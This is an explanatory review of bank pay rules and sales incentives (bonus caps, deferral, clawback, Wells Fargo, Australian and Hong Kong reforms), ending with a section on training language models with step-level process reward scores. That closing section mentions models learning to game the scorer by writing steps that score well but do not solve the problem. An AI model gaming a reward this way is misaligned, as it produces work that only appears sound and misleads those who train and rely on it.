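Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found no fall in risk after the EU introduced its cap on bonuses, though they describe their evidence as "only suggestive". In a 2019 draft of the paper, they compared executives at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries. Some had contracts in 2013 that allowed bonuses of more than twice their fixed pay, and in a few cases about seven times. The others already complied with the cap.

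After the cap, the affected executives received about €0.5 million less in bonuses than the others, but their fixed pay rose enough that their expected total pay didn't change significantly. Banks mostly kept the same performance targets but paid less for meeting them. The exodus of talented executives, which was the banks' main warning, did not happen. Departures increased mainly at banks that were doing badly.

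The draft reports that risk rose at the banks with the most affected executives. Their share prices became more volatile, the cost of insuring their debt went up, and they contributed more to systemic risk. Koetter, in *Study on Europe's top bankers*, compares high fixed pay to insurance, since an executive who gets paid whatever happens has less to lose by taking risks. This is plausible, but other parts of their pay changed too. The draft estimates that the average affected executive had 8 percentage points more of their pay deferred and 11 points more of it in shares. If deferral and shares make executives cautious, the extra risk is harder to explain.

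De Angelis and colleagues studied the removal of the UK's bonus cap. They compared UK banks with EU banks, which remained under the cap, before and after two announcements: the UK government's 2022 statement that it would abolish the cap, and the regulators' confirmation in October 2023. Total pay for top managers at UK banks rose by 18.7% relative to EU banks. Variable pay rose by 32.1%, while fixed pay fell by 15.4%.

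The researchers found little sign of a rise in tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. The cost of insuring UK banks' debt didn't clearly increase either, though it may have started to drift upwards in early 2025. But beta, which measures how strongly a bank's shares move with the market, rose by about 0.3 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second, or 15% to 22% of the average. UK banks also borrowed more relative to their own capital.

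One explanation is that executives with large bonuses prefer market risk because they can protect their personal wealth more easily against a general fall in share prices than against trouble at their own bank. The timing raises doubts, though, because UK banks couldn't pay the larger bonuses until more than a year after the first announcement, and that announcement coincided with turmoil in UK financial markets. Investors may have anticipated the change, or something else may have moved the shares.

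Beta rose after the EU introduced the cap, according to the 2019 draft, and rose again after the UK removed it. The cap could have had different effects at different times, but it seems more likely that other events influenced at least one of the results.

The UK evidence on pay is clearer. After the bonus cap ended, the UK banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 increased their ratio of variable to fixed pay for top managers nearly twice as much as other UK banks did. Almost ten years under the cap had restricted how these banks paid people without changing how they preferred to pay them. Shareholders didn't obviously benefit, since UK banks' share prices didn't rise relative to those of EU banks and their return on equity fell. De Angelis and colleagues suspect that banks bid up senior staff's pay once the cap was gone.

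### How banks adapted

Sakalauskaite and Harris studied how banks respond to pay rules, using unusually detailed confidential records of material risk takers at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019. The records included many people well below board level.

About a third of these people received bonuses larger than their fixed pay, which was possible because their banks could use the 200% limit. Only about 4% received bonuses above 175% of fixed pay, close to that limit. The following year, their fixed pay grew about 5 percentage points faster than that of colleagues whose bonuses were between 100% and 175%, mainly through role-based allowances, which are fixed payments attached to a particular job. Total pay didn't change significantly.

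Replacing bonus with fixed pay leaves the bank with less pay it can defer or reclaim. Suppose a banker earns £100,000 in fixed pay and a £300,000 bonus, and the bank defers 40% of the bonus, or £120,000. To comply with the 200% cap without cutting total pay, the bank can raise fixed pay to about £133,000 and reduce the bonus to £267,000. It then defers only about £107,000, and the extra £33,000 of fixed pay is not subject to malus or clawback.

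Banks also adapted when the UK lengthened bonus deferral in 2016. The minimum deferral period rose to seven years for the most senior managers and five for some other senior staff, and stayed at three for everyone else. Because the minimum now differed between groups of staff, Sakalauskaite and Harris could compare people at the same banks. They looked at "extra" deferral, the part of a bonus that a bank defers beyond the legal minimum.

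| Minimum deferral from 2016 | Extra deferral, 2015 | Extra deferral, 2016 | Extra deferral, 2017 | Average growth in total pay, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years | 12.8% of bonus | 6.9% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Five years | 3.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| Three years (unchanged) | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 6.8% |

Extra deferral roughly halved for people whose waiting period grew, then partly recovered in 2017. This side effect offset little of the reform. People whose waiting period rose to five years had 54% of their bonuses deferred in 2015 and 52% in 2016, so banks held nearly the same share of their bonuses for considerably longer.

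The pay rises may have been more expensive. In a larger sample that also covered 2014 and 2017, total pay rose about 3% more for people with longer deferral than for their colleagues. Some of this could reflect promotions, which the data don't record, or the extra responsibilities that the UK gave the most senior managers in the same year. But people whose deferral period changed to five years didn't have those responsibilities, and their pay also rose faster.

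In 2025 the UK cut deferral to a uniform four-year period (ISS, *UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update*, 2025), so researchers can repeat the comparison in reverse. If longer deferral raised pay, the most senior managers' pay should now grow more slowly than that of colleagues whose deferral period changed less.

### Does less risk mean less misconduct?

Most of these studies measure risk through share prices, borrowing or the cost of insuring a bank's debt, which are poor measures of misconduct. A bank that earns steady income by cheating its customers may look safer than one that lends honestly to risky businesses. A pay rule could therefore make a bank's shares less volatile without protecting its customers.

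Kolasinski and Yang (2018) came closer to measuring misconduct. They examined how soon chief executives of US financial institutions could sell the shares and options they had received. According to Ruigrok and Lin, institutions paid less in legal settlements and fines for fraud when their chief executives had to wait longer. De Angelis and colleagues report that the study also found that institutions whose chief executives could sell sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) and were more likely to get into financial distress.

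This is probably the best field evidence that delaying pay reduces misconduct, but regulators hadn't assigned the waiting periods. A cautious board might make its chief executive wait longer and also supervise the sales staff more closely, in which case some of the apparent effect of delayed pay would come from supervision. The study also measures misconduct by settlements and fines, which include only what someone discovered and pursued. It concerns chief executives, who rarely deal with customers themselves.

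#### Clawback and company accounts

Research on clawback mostly concerns misstatements, which are errors or falsehoods in a company's published accounts. Velte's 2020 review, which Ruigrok and Lin summarise, covered 44 studies, 42 of which used US companies. Almost all examined companies that had adopted clawback voluntarily. The studies consistently found fewer misstatements and fewer restatements, in which a company corrects its accounts. Companies that chose to adopt clawback also made fewer excessive investments.

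Studies of voluntary clawback usually exclude financial companies, including banks, because those that received US bailout money after the financial crisis had to accept clawback. Babenko and colleagues (2023) included them in a study of all US listed companies from 1996 to 2017. Companies that adopted clawback gave their top executives fewer stock options and became less risky, even after the researchers allowed for several other causes of risk. But most listed companies aren't banks, so the average effect could be quite different from the effect on banks.

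The fall in restatements may also overstate the improvement, because an executive who will lose money if the company corrects its accounts has a reason to keep them accurate but also to resist correcting any errors. The fall in misstatements is better evidence, although researchers often learn of a misstatement only after someone has exposed it.

Executives may also switch to ways of raising profit that clawback doesn't cover. Suppose a bank's chief executive needs another $10 million of profit to earn a bonus. Recording next year's income early would make the accounts false and put the bonus at risk. Cutting $10 million from the compliance department would also raise profit enough, but the accounts would stay accurate. A clawback that depends on a restatement of the accounts wouldn't apply, even though the cut could harm customers more than false accounts would. In studies that count only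 misstatements, this switch would look like an improvement.

Clawback can also affect the level of pay. Ruigrok and Lin cite three studies in which total pay rose after companies adopted clawback, though all three excluded financial companies. In one, the increase came from more long-term incentives, so companies were at least paying more for lasting results. Ruigrok and Lin recommend that Switzerland adopt clawback for bankers, but warn against overstating its benefits.

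### Can a threat work if banks never use it?

Companies rarely reclaim pay, even though many more contracts now allow them to. Ruigrok and Lin found few or no precedents for successful large-scale clawbacks in most countries. Wells Fargo, which reclaimed pay from executives after its sales scandal, is a prominent exception.

Clawback can work even if banks rarely use it. If every banker believed the threat, nobody would break the rules and banks would have nothing to reclaim. A clawback also adds to other penalties. Suppose the banker who stood to gain 100 from misconduct would also lose a job worth 800 if caught. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected loss from dismissal alone is 80, which is less than the gain. Adding the clawback of 300 raises the expected loss to 110, which is more than the gain, so the clawback would change the banker's decision without the bank ever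 having to use it.

Ruigrok and Lin suggest that executives can also agree to a clawback policy to show good faith, and that companies can adopt one to show that they intend to punish misconduct. This fits Babenko and colleagues' finding that companies attracted more institutional investors, such as pension funds, after adopting clawback.

The UK pay rises are weak evidence that bankers take the threat of malus seriously. At a discount rate of 4%, spreading a payment evenly over five years instead of three reduces its value by about 3.5%. Banks deferred about half of these bonuses, and bonuses made up about half of total pay, so the delay alone cost the affected bankers a little under 1% of their pay, but their pay rose about 3% more than their colleagues' did. Sakalauskaite and Harris suggest that banks may also have been compensating staff for the greater risk of losing deferred money.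 But much of that money was in shares, so staff may have been more worried about the share price than about malus.

An unused threat of clawback works only while staff believe the bank would carry it out. The number of clawbacks is therefore more informative when compared with the number of times a bank had grounds for one. The threat may be working if clawbacks are rare because serious cases are rare, but if serious cases keep appearing and banks still let people keep the money, staff will learn that they have almost no chance of losing it. The Silicon Valley Bank committee knew about poor risk management and left bonuses alone, which is a bad sign because cutting a bonus is much easier than reclaiming one.

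### The three US banks that failed in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed with most of the recommended safeguards in place. GAO compared them with seven similar banks that survived and found that all ten had clawback policies. More than half of those policies covered excessive risk-taking or breaches of risk rules as well as false accounts. Long-term bonuses at the ten banks generally depended on three years of results, and the banks paid them in shares after a delay. First Republic paid its chief executive $17.8 million, about twice the median at the surviving banks, but pay at the other two failed banks was close to that median.

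The use of conduct measures doesn't clearly distinguish the banks that failed from those that survived either. Silicon Valley Bank based its executives' bonuses entirely on financial measures, which was unusual. Signature Bank also failed, although it based 34% of its executives' annual bonus on non-financial measures, including prudent risk management and the bank's reputation with regulators. But the annual bonus was only about 28% of their pay, so these measures determined less than a tenth of the total.

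The ten banks mostly paid in similar ways, so pay can't easily explain why only three of them failed. But the same incentives could have led all ten to take too much risk, with only the unluckiest or worst managed failing. Comparing banks with such similar pay can reveal little about its effect.

The executives also had a great deal to lose. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank still owned shares that had been worth $22.8 million at the end of 2022, and the chief executive of Signature Bank owned shares that had been worth $23.8 million. These stakes didn't prevent the failures, perhaps because the executives didn't recognise how much danger their banks were in, and a bonus scheme can't deter people from taking risks they don't see.

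But 15 current and former executives at the three banks had disposed of about $214 million in shares between January 2021 and March 2023, before the failures. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive accounted for $30.7 million of that. Malus could not recover this money, and a clawback policy that covered only false accounts would not have recovered it either if the accounts were accurate.

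## What happened when banks changed how they pay sales staff?

One US bank made riskier loans after it began paying loan officers by volume, and staff at another opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Australian banks have since cut the rewards for sales and started judging how staff treat customers. Their pay policies changed a great deal, but later reviews didn't measure whether customers were harmed less.

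### Paying loan officers by volume

The bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied had paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary for years. Its competitors were paying by volume, and in 2005 it tried doing the same with about half of the more than 130 officers in its New England division. It cut their salaries by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the total value of an officer's loans, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how quickly the officer made decisions.

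The officers didn't choose their group. The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from mergers, and it introduced the bonus in only one of them. In 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans, so differences that appeared in 2005 probably came from the new scheme. (The scheme also gave officers a new task, finding customers, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the pay from the effect of the job.)

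Officers on the bonus didn't bring in noticeably more or better applications, but they approved 59% of those they received, compared with 44% to 51% in the groups on fixed pay. They also lent more to each borrower. About 17% of their approved loans were for more than the borrower had requested, compared with 3.5% among the other officers.

Within a year, 5.2% of the bonus group's loans had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 4.2% of loans made under fixed pay. The gap is slightly wider after adjusting for differences between officers, industries and months. Officers in the bonus group also made 31% more loans, so the number of bad loans rose faster than the rate. An officer who would have made 100 loans under fixed pay, with about four defaults, could expect to make 131 with bonuses, with about seven defaults.

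The scheme had a safeguard similar to a conduct gateway. Officers could earn the bonus only if a review after approval found unsatisfactory work in no more than 5% of their loans. Defaults still rose, perhaps because reviewers found little to object to in the paperwork. The officers' personal risk ratings carried about two-thirds less weight in approval decisions than under fixed pay, and a reviewer can't easily tell from a file that an officer ignored a doubt.

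The bonus for quick decisions rewarded the process in a sense, since speed is part of how an officer works. Decisions had taken around 40 days on average, and with the bonus they came about three days sooner. But faster decisions probably leave less time for careful checking, so rewarding speed may have made the lending worse.

The bank's risk department noticed the defaults, and in 2006 the bank put everyone back on fixed pay. The researchers have no data on later applications, so they can't tell whether the officers became careful again.

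### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, the harm fell mainly on customers. For years the bank set its branches goals for selling more products to each customer, aiming for eight per household. Managers tracked sales closely, and staff who fell short risked losing their jobs. Some staff met their goals by opening accounts and ordering cards without customers' permission. According to the *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Report* (Sedgwick, 2017), a study of pay at Australian banks, Wells Fargo staff opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 500,000 credit card accounts this way. The bank later raised its own estimate to as many as 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts.

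Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over these practices, but it kept the sales goals. Dismissal is about the harshest penalty an employer has, and it didn't solve the problem. Staff could also lose their jobs for missing a sales goal, which a manager could see at once, whereas an unauthorised account might go unnoticed for years.

US authorities fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, with $100 million going to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The chief executive, John Stumpf, then gave up about $41 million in shares he had not yet received, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, gave up about $19 million. In April 2017 the board took back another $28 million from Stumpf and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's share options. Only the $28 million was clawback, and the rest was malus. The executives lost this pay after the fines and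 the publicity, although the bank had been dismissing junior staff over the same misconduct for five years.

Wells Fargo ended product sales goals in its branches in October 2016 and introduced a new pay plan the following January. The plan put more weight on customer service, on whether customers used their accounts, and on the results of the whole branch. It also made fixed salary a larger share of pay. Some of these measures still rewarded outcomes, but staff no longer gained much by opening accounts that nobody used. The bank made all these changes at once, under intense scrutiny, so we can't tell from its later record which one mattered.

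### What Australian banks agreed to change

The Australian reforms come closer to rewarding the process. In 2016 the banks' trade association asked Stephen Sedgwick, a former Australian Public Service Commissioner, to review how banks paid tellers, sales staff and their managers. The finance workers' union complained that the banks had set the terms of the review and left out the areas where scandals had occurred (Money Management, *Sedgwick report overlooks scandal-ridden areas*).

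Almost every bank was then using scorecards or bonuses tied to particular targets. Some mortgage sales staff could earn bonuses of several times their fixed pay, and up to six times in isolated cases. Many schemes had accelerators, which pay a higher rate for each sale once someone passes a target. These make the last few sales before a deadline especially valuable to the seller, whether or not they suit the customer.

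Sedgwick didn't find enough evidence of widespread harm to recommend banning all sales-based pay. But he thought some practices carried an unacceptable risk, and he made 21 recommendations for banks to complete by their 2020 performance year. The main ones for staff pay were these:

- Banks should stop paying bonuses directly for sales or for reaching sales targets, and should remove accelerators.
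- A bonus should depend on an overall assessment of the person's work. Financial measures should count for no more than 50% of a scorecard at first, and no more than 33% by 2020.
- Financial measures that remain should not favour one product over another.
- Staff should have to meet a minimum standard of behaviour to receive any bonus.
- Bonuses should become a relatively small proportion of fixed pay.

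Other recommendations covered promotion and performance reviews, the pay of senior executives, and leaderboards, which rank staff by their sales. Sedgwick included these because a bank can remove a sales bonus and still reward sales in other ways. Staff had told him that the pressure to sell unsuitable products came less from their small bonuses than from the fear of losing their jobs or missing a promotion. Cutting bonuses alone might also have left much of the pressure in place at Wells Fargo.

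Some banks moved quickly. In its *Media Statement* (2017), Westpac accepted all the review's recommendations and described basing tellers' bonuses only on service and rewarding personal bankers equally for service and sales. In 2019 a royal commission on misconduct in finance told banks to implement the review in full. According to a summary by PwC (2019), it also recommended that financial companies check each year whether front-line pay reflects "not only what staff do, but also how they do it".

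### Judging the "what" and the "how"

By 2021, most Australian banks assessed both what employees achieved and how they achieved it (Sedgwick, 2021, *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Final Report*). A bank might assess a mortgage seller on the number of loans arranged and the time each application took, but also on whether the seller listened to the customer, explained the loan clearly and followed the bank's rules. Managers judged how employees worked by sitting in on meetings, listening to recorded calls, reading files and looking at complaints.

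Several banks gave the "what" (sales) and the "how" (behaviour) equal weight, so a seller rated 5 out of 5 for sales and 1 out of 5 for behaviour would still average 3. Banks therefore added a second mechanism. About half of those with bonuses used a conduct gateway. The other half used a modifier, which reduces the bonus according to how serious the breach was, typically by at least 20% for a moderate breach and by 100% for a severe one. Sedgwick had warned in 2017 that gateways are all or nothing, and that a bank can make finer distinctions by scoring behaviour directly.

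The weight on financial measures fell in every role.

| Role | Highest weight on financial measures, 2018 | Highest weight, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 45% | 30% |
| General sellers | 100% | 35% |
| Home lenders | 85% | 35%, apart from one scorecard at 80% that was under review |
| Financial advisers | 40% | 25% |
| Managers | 100% | 35% |

Accelerators had disappeared, and nearly all banks had limited bonuses to 50% of fixed pay or less. One large bank still offered some home lenders more than that but had promised to stop. Five banks no longer paid tellers bonuses.

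These changes weakened the reward for sales at least as much as they strengthened the reward for conduct. For example, a home lender with fixed pay of A$100,000 could once earn another A$100,000 from sales. If bonuses are limited to 50% of fixed pay, the largest possible bonus is A$50,000. If financial measures count for 33% of that and conduct for half, the most the lender can earn for financial results is A$16,500, more than 80% less than before, and the most for conduct is A$25,000, up from nothing. Each change should encourage more careful selling, and in the theoretical example a lower commission also made a modest payment for diligence more effective. So even clear evidence of better conduct wouldn't show that the reward for conduct had caused it.

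Some of the remaining sales incentives were hard to see. A few banks treated referrals as a measure of productivity or customer service, but counted a referral as successful only if it led to a sale. Others scored staff on customers' "needs met", which also required a sale. When Sedgwick reclassified such measures as financial, the true weight of financial measures exceeded 33% at several banks, though usually only slightly. He judged that five banks had not fully met that limit.

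Banks made less progress in measuring what happened to customers. Thirteen used a version of the Net Promoter Score, which asks customers how likely they are to recommend the bank, but a customer can be delighted to get a mortgage and discover two years later that it is too large to repay. Sedgwick also found that some bankers treated the sale itself as proof of a good outcome because a mortgage meets the customer's need for a home.

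### What staff said

The 2021 review used questionnaires from 17 banks, more than 600 documents, interviews with senior staff and a survey of employees at 18 banks. About 13,760 people answered the survey, or 37% of those eligible. The average score was 0.6 on a scale from −2 (a workplace focused entirely on sales) to +2 (one focused entirely on customers).

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
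| My manager puts the customer at the heart of all decisions | 85% |
| My manager or team leader approves if I warn a customer that a product may not be suitable | 75% |
| I generally know who in my team sells the most and the least | 58% |
| My career progression depends mostly on my sales results | 43% |
| My manager judges my referrals largely by whether they lead to sales | 37% |
| My team has some kind of leaderboard for sales | Over 30% |
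| I feel pressure to make sales, to the detriment of customers | 18% |

Most of these answers are encouraging, but several years into the reform, 18% of respondents felt pressure to sell in ways that were bad for customers. If respondents were typical of the 37,000 eligible staff, that is about 6,700 people.

The staff's answers about leaderboards surprised the banks, because all but one had told Sedgwick that they no longer used them. The union supplied examples of branches that still ranked individuals by referrals or by the value of the mortgages they sold. Executives suggested that staff might have mistaken comparisons between teams for rankings of individuals, and in a small branch everyone may know who sells the most. Probably some staff were describing real leaderboards and others were mistaken. At one or two banks, staff who reported rankings still considered their employer relatively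 focused on customers, so a leaderboard may do less damage where managers clearly value good service.

Staff also described bonuses differently from the policy documents. Of the staff who could earn a bonus, 64% thought it depended partly on sales, revenue or winning new customers. They may have been right, because the recommendations allowed financial measures to count for up to a third. Staff who believed their bonus depended on service, managing risk or the bank's values rated their workplace as more focused on customers. This doesn't show that such bonuses improve behaviour, because a well-run bank may have both better bonuses and better managers.

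Sedgwick concluded that the changes had substantially reduced the risk that banks would sell customers unsuitable products. This is a reasonable judgement about the banks' policies, and it fits most of what staff said. But the review did not estimate how many unsuitable loans or insurance policies the banks sold before and after the reform. The staff survey was new in 2021, so it couldn't show how opinions had changed. Ten banks, mostly the larger ones, sent the survey to their own staff and passed on the answers, so some respondents may have been cautious despite the promise of anonymity.

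Complaints and misconduct records would be a better guide to harm, and Sedgwick urged regulators to keep publishing complaints data, but these records would still be hard to interpret. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles disputes that banks and customers can't settle, only opened in November 2018, when banks were already changing their pay. Its totals also change for reasons unrelated to sales pay, including scams, floods and interest rates. A useful comparison would track complaints about unsuitable sales of a particular product, per unit sold, for several years after the sale.

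Sedgwick's 2017 report offers a little more evidence that banks can afford such reforms. It cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which UK banks reported that removing sales from performance assessments had not noticeably hurt their business. The banks had reason to defend a policy they had chosen, though they would also have wanted to know if it was losing them money.

### Hong Kong's 20 banks

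A larger survey in Hong Kong found many of the same problems. In 2021, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, examined front-line incentives at 20 retail banks. Its *Focused Review on Incentive Systems of Front Offices in Retail Banks* (2022) includes a survey completed by 17,559 staff, or 70% of those invited. This makes the survey less likely than the Australian one to have missed a particular group. The review also draws on 300 interviews, 60 group discussions and the banks' policies.

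Staff reported better treatment of customers at banks with more customer-focused incentives, less emphasis on financial targets and more emphasis on values. This is what one would expect if sales incentives cause harm. However, the same staff described both the incentives and the treatment of customers, and those who like their employer may answer both sets of questions favourably.

The HKMA also found that banks punished bad conduct far more often than they rewarded good conduct. Staff with better non-financial results didn't earn much more than those with worse ones. A measure's weight on a scorecard has little effect if everybody gets nearly the same mark on it.

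Suppose a bank gives conduct a weight of 67% and sales a weight of 33%. Managers give almost everyone between 75 and 85 out of 100 for conduct, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while sales scores have a standard deviation of 20. After weighting, the standard deviations are about 2 points for conduct and 6.6 for sales. If the two scores are unrelated, sales account for more than 90% of the variation in the final scores even though conduct has twice the weight, so an ambitious employee would soon learn to concentrate on sales.

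A test Sedgwick proposed in 2021 would catch this. It requires that sales explain less than 33% of the variation in bonuses among people in the same role. A bank could calculate that share from its own payroll, and it would be much more informative than the weights on a scorecard.

### Formulas or managers' judgement?

In 2017 most Australian banks used formulas to turn scores into bonuses. By 2021 managers' judgement had become the main method. A manager might decide how to rate each part of someone's work, how to combine the ratings, and how large a bonus to pay. The main exception was home-lending staff, whose bonuses were still set largely by formula at four of 14 banks that employed them.

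The argument for basing bonuses on managers' judgement rather than a formula is that employees find it harder to game. Under a formula, a seller who is two mortgages short of a target in the last week of the year knows exactly how much extra pay those mortgages would bring, and may push them on customers who don't need them. A seller who has already reached the target may hold new sales back until January. Under a discretionary scheme, the extra pay is uncertain, and the manager can mark sellers down for how they made their sales. Many Australian banks also began reviewing performance throughout the year, which gives staff less reason to rush before one deadline.

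A manager who uses judgement can also consider things that are hard to count. Persuading a worried customer to borrow less may be the best work an employee does all month, but a formula might record it as a smaller sale. A manager can also allow for one branch having wealthier customers than another.

Most banks further weakened the link between bonuses and individual sales by paying bonuses from a shared pool, whose size depended on the results of the division or the whole bank. If the pool were 10% of profit and 5,000 people shared it equally, a sale that added A$1,000 to profit would add A$100 to the pool and two cents to the seller's bonus. In practice, managers divided the pool by comparing employees with one another, so a seller whose sales earned a better rating could still gain at colleagues' expense. In the Bank of England experiments, people took more risk when they had to outperform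 their peers.

Judgement has serious weaknesses too. Two managers may reward the same behaviour differently, and employees can't easily check why. In the Australian survey, some staff wrote that favouritism or arbitrary decisions determined their bonuses. Managers weighing many measures may rely on the ones that are easiest to compare, which usually include sales figures. A manager who rose through the bank by selling may believe that the best sellers are the best employees.

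Almost all the Australian banks also gave senior executives goals for expanding their mortgage lending relative to the market. The banks couldn't all gain market share, so some executives were bound to fall behind and had a reason to press their staff for more sales. An outsider could at least find that pressure in the written rules of a pay formula, but under a discretionary scheme a manager can apply it in a conversation about "productivity" that leaves no trace in the bank's pay policy.

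Uncertainty about the bonus weakens good incentives as well as bad ones. If sellers can't predict what an extra mortgage will earn them, they probably can't predict what an hour of careful explanation will earn either. According to the HKMA, Hong Kong staff tended to see rewards for good customer outcomes as less transparent and less consistent. This is a problem for a bank that hopes to motivate careful work, though it may not bother one that wants to discourage aggressive selling.

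Most Australian banks tried to control these problems with calibration meetings, where managers compare their ratings and must justify them. Sedgwick wanted every bank that relied on judgement to make the meetings compulsory, and people from outside the sales line, such as risk staff, to challenge the results. That seems right, but if sales managers share a bias, meeting will only lead them to apply it more consistently. Banks would also need to check whether the people with the highest ratings treat customers better, for instance by having someone who doesn't know the ratings review a random sample of their sales.

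On balance, managers' judgement seems a better way to reward good conduct than a sales formula, because much of good conduct is hard to specify in advance. But it probably makes it harder for outsiders to see what a bank rewards. The most sensible scheme may combine the two, with fixed limits on what anyone can earn from sales and managers using their judgement within those limits. Australian banks have broadly adopted this approach.

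### Could mortgage brokers serve as a comparison group?

Mortgage brokers, who arrange loans from several banks but are not bank employees, kept their volume commissions. In 2017 Sedgwick recommended that brokers' pay no longer be directly linked to loan size. The government kept the link, so brokers still earn more when customers borrow more. In principle, one could compare how brokers' loans and bank staff's loans performed before and after the staff's pay changed. If staff loans improved more, the pay reform might explain the difference.

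The two groups already differed before the reform. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Gerard Brody responds to the Sedgwick Review* cites a finding by Australia's securities regulator that loans made by brokers were 25% more likely to go into arrears. That may partly reflect the commissions, but brokers may also attract customers with less secure finances. This gap wouldn't invalidate the comparison if the two groups' arrears would have moved in parallel without the reform, but there are at least three reasons to doubt that.

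Brokers' incentives also changed. They lost some extra payments for volume, and their commission now depends on how much a customer actually draws rather than the maximum the bank agrees to lend. The law also began to require them to act in their customers' best interests. If these changes made brokers more careful, the comparison would understate the reform's effect on bank staff.

People also moved between the groups. Some home lenders left their banks because of the pay changes, and they could still earn commissions as brokers. This is the same self-selection problem as with deferred pay. If the lenders who left had made riskier loans, the bank's arrears would fall even if nobody lent more carefully, and the brokers' arrears might rise. Sedgwick notes that good and ethical sellers left too, so the bias could run in either direction.

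Banks were due to finish the reform in 2020. Many Australian borrowers paused their repayments that year because of the pandemic, so arrears were a poor sign of whether a loan was sound.

Brokers could therefore serve as a rough check but not as a clean control group. A more convincing study would follow the same home-lending staff over time, leaving out those who changed jobs, and compare banks that reformed pay early with those that did so late. Australian banks reformed pay at different speeds between 2017 and 2021, and they hold records of every loan, who sold it and how that person was paid.

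## What happens when AI systems are trained on their steps instead of their answers?

Training language models on their steps often makes their mathematical reasoning sounder and sometimes helps them get more answers right. But when a second model scores the steps, the model being trained can learn to write steps that score well but don't help solve the problem. In 2025 many developers went back to rewarding answers that a program can check, and some researchers now use step scores only where the answers give no guidance. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, where a model has few chances to cheat.

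### How developers build a process reward model

Developers start by having a language model write solutions to many problems. A program splits each solution into steps, usually at line breaks, and people or other programs label the steps as correct or incorrect. The developers then train a second model, the scorer, to predict the labels. It reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, and outputs a number r between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the step is correct. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual penalty that training tries to reduce:

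−y · log r − (1 − y) · log(1 − r)

Here y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. If a step is wrong, the loss is 0.92 for a score of 0.6 and 4.61 for a score of 0.99, so training discourages confident mistakes most.

Labelling the steps is the expensive part of this training. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted every step before the mistake as correct and everything from it onwards as incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

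A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, and label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can mislabel steps, since a model may recover from a wrong one. Other developers use formal verification software, which can prove that a step follows from earlier ones. It only works on problems that someone can translate into the software's language.

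Developers use the finished scorer in two main ways. In selection, a language model writes many solutions to the same problem and the scorer picks the best, without changing the model. In training, the scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model becomes more likely to write steps that score well.

### A right answer from wrong steps

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells half the rolls. How many are left? The table shows three possible three-step solutions, with an invented score for each step. Multiplying a solution's scores gives an estimate of the chance that all its steps are correct.

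| Solution | Outcome reward | Step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48. Half of 48 is 24. So 24 are left. | 1 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 6 × 8 = 46. Half of 46 is 24. So 24 are left. | 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 6 × 8 = 48. Half of 48 is 22. So 22 are left. | 0 | 0.98, 0.06, 0.90 | 0.05 |

An outcome reward is the same for the first two solutions, so it reinforces "6 × 8 = 46" whenever a second mistake cancels it. The third solution gets no reward, even though its multiplication is right. A developer who uses the individual step scores can reward that multiplication and penalise the division.

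Real models make similar mistakes. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that was trained only on whether its answers were right. When asked how many face masks someone uses every two days, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the correct answer of 12.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model and primary-school math word problems. One version of the model learned from its own solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which is a form of process feedback even though it involves no scorer. The researchers then added scorers trained either on final answers or on human labels for individual steps.

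| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer of 96 | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer of 96 | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Answer-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions favoured by an answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
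| Imitation, then an answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the main result. Both kinds of feedback led to almost the same share of wrong answers, but among right answers, faulty reasoning was much more common from the model trained on answers. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 3.8% in the last row would be 0.5% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 7.1% if one was enough. By the same two standards, the 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% and 22.8%.

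The last two rows are more surprising, because the scorer trained only on final answers did about as well as the one trained on human step labels. Its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Feedback on outcomes therefore produced a scorer that checked the process, at least in arithmetic, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

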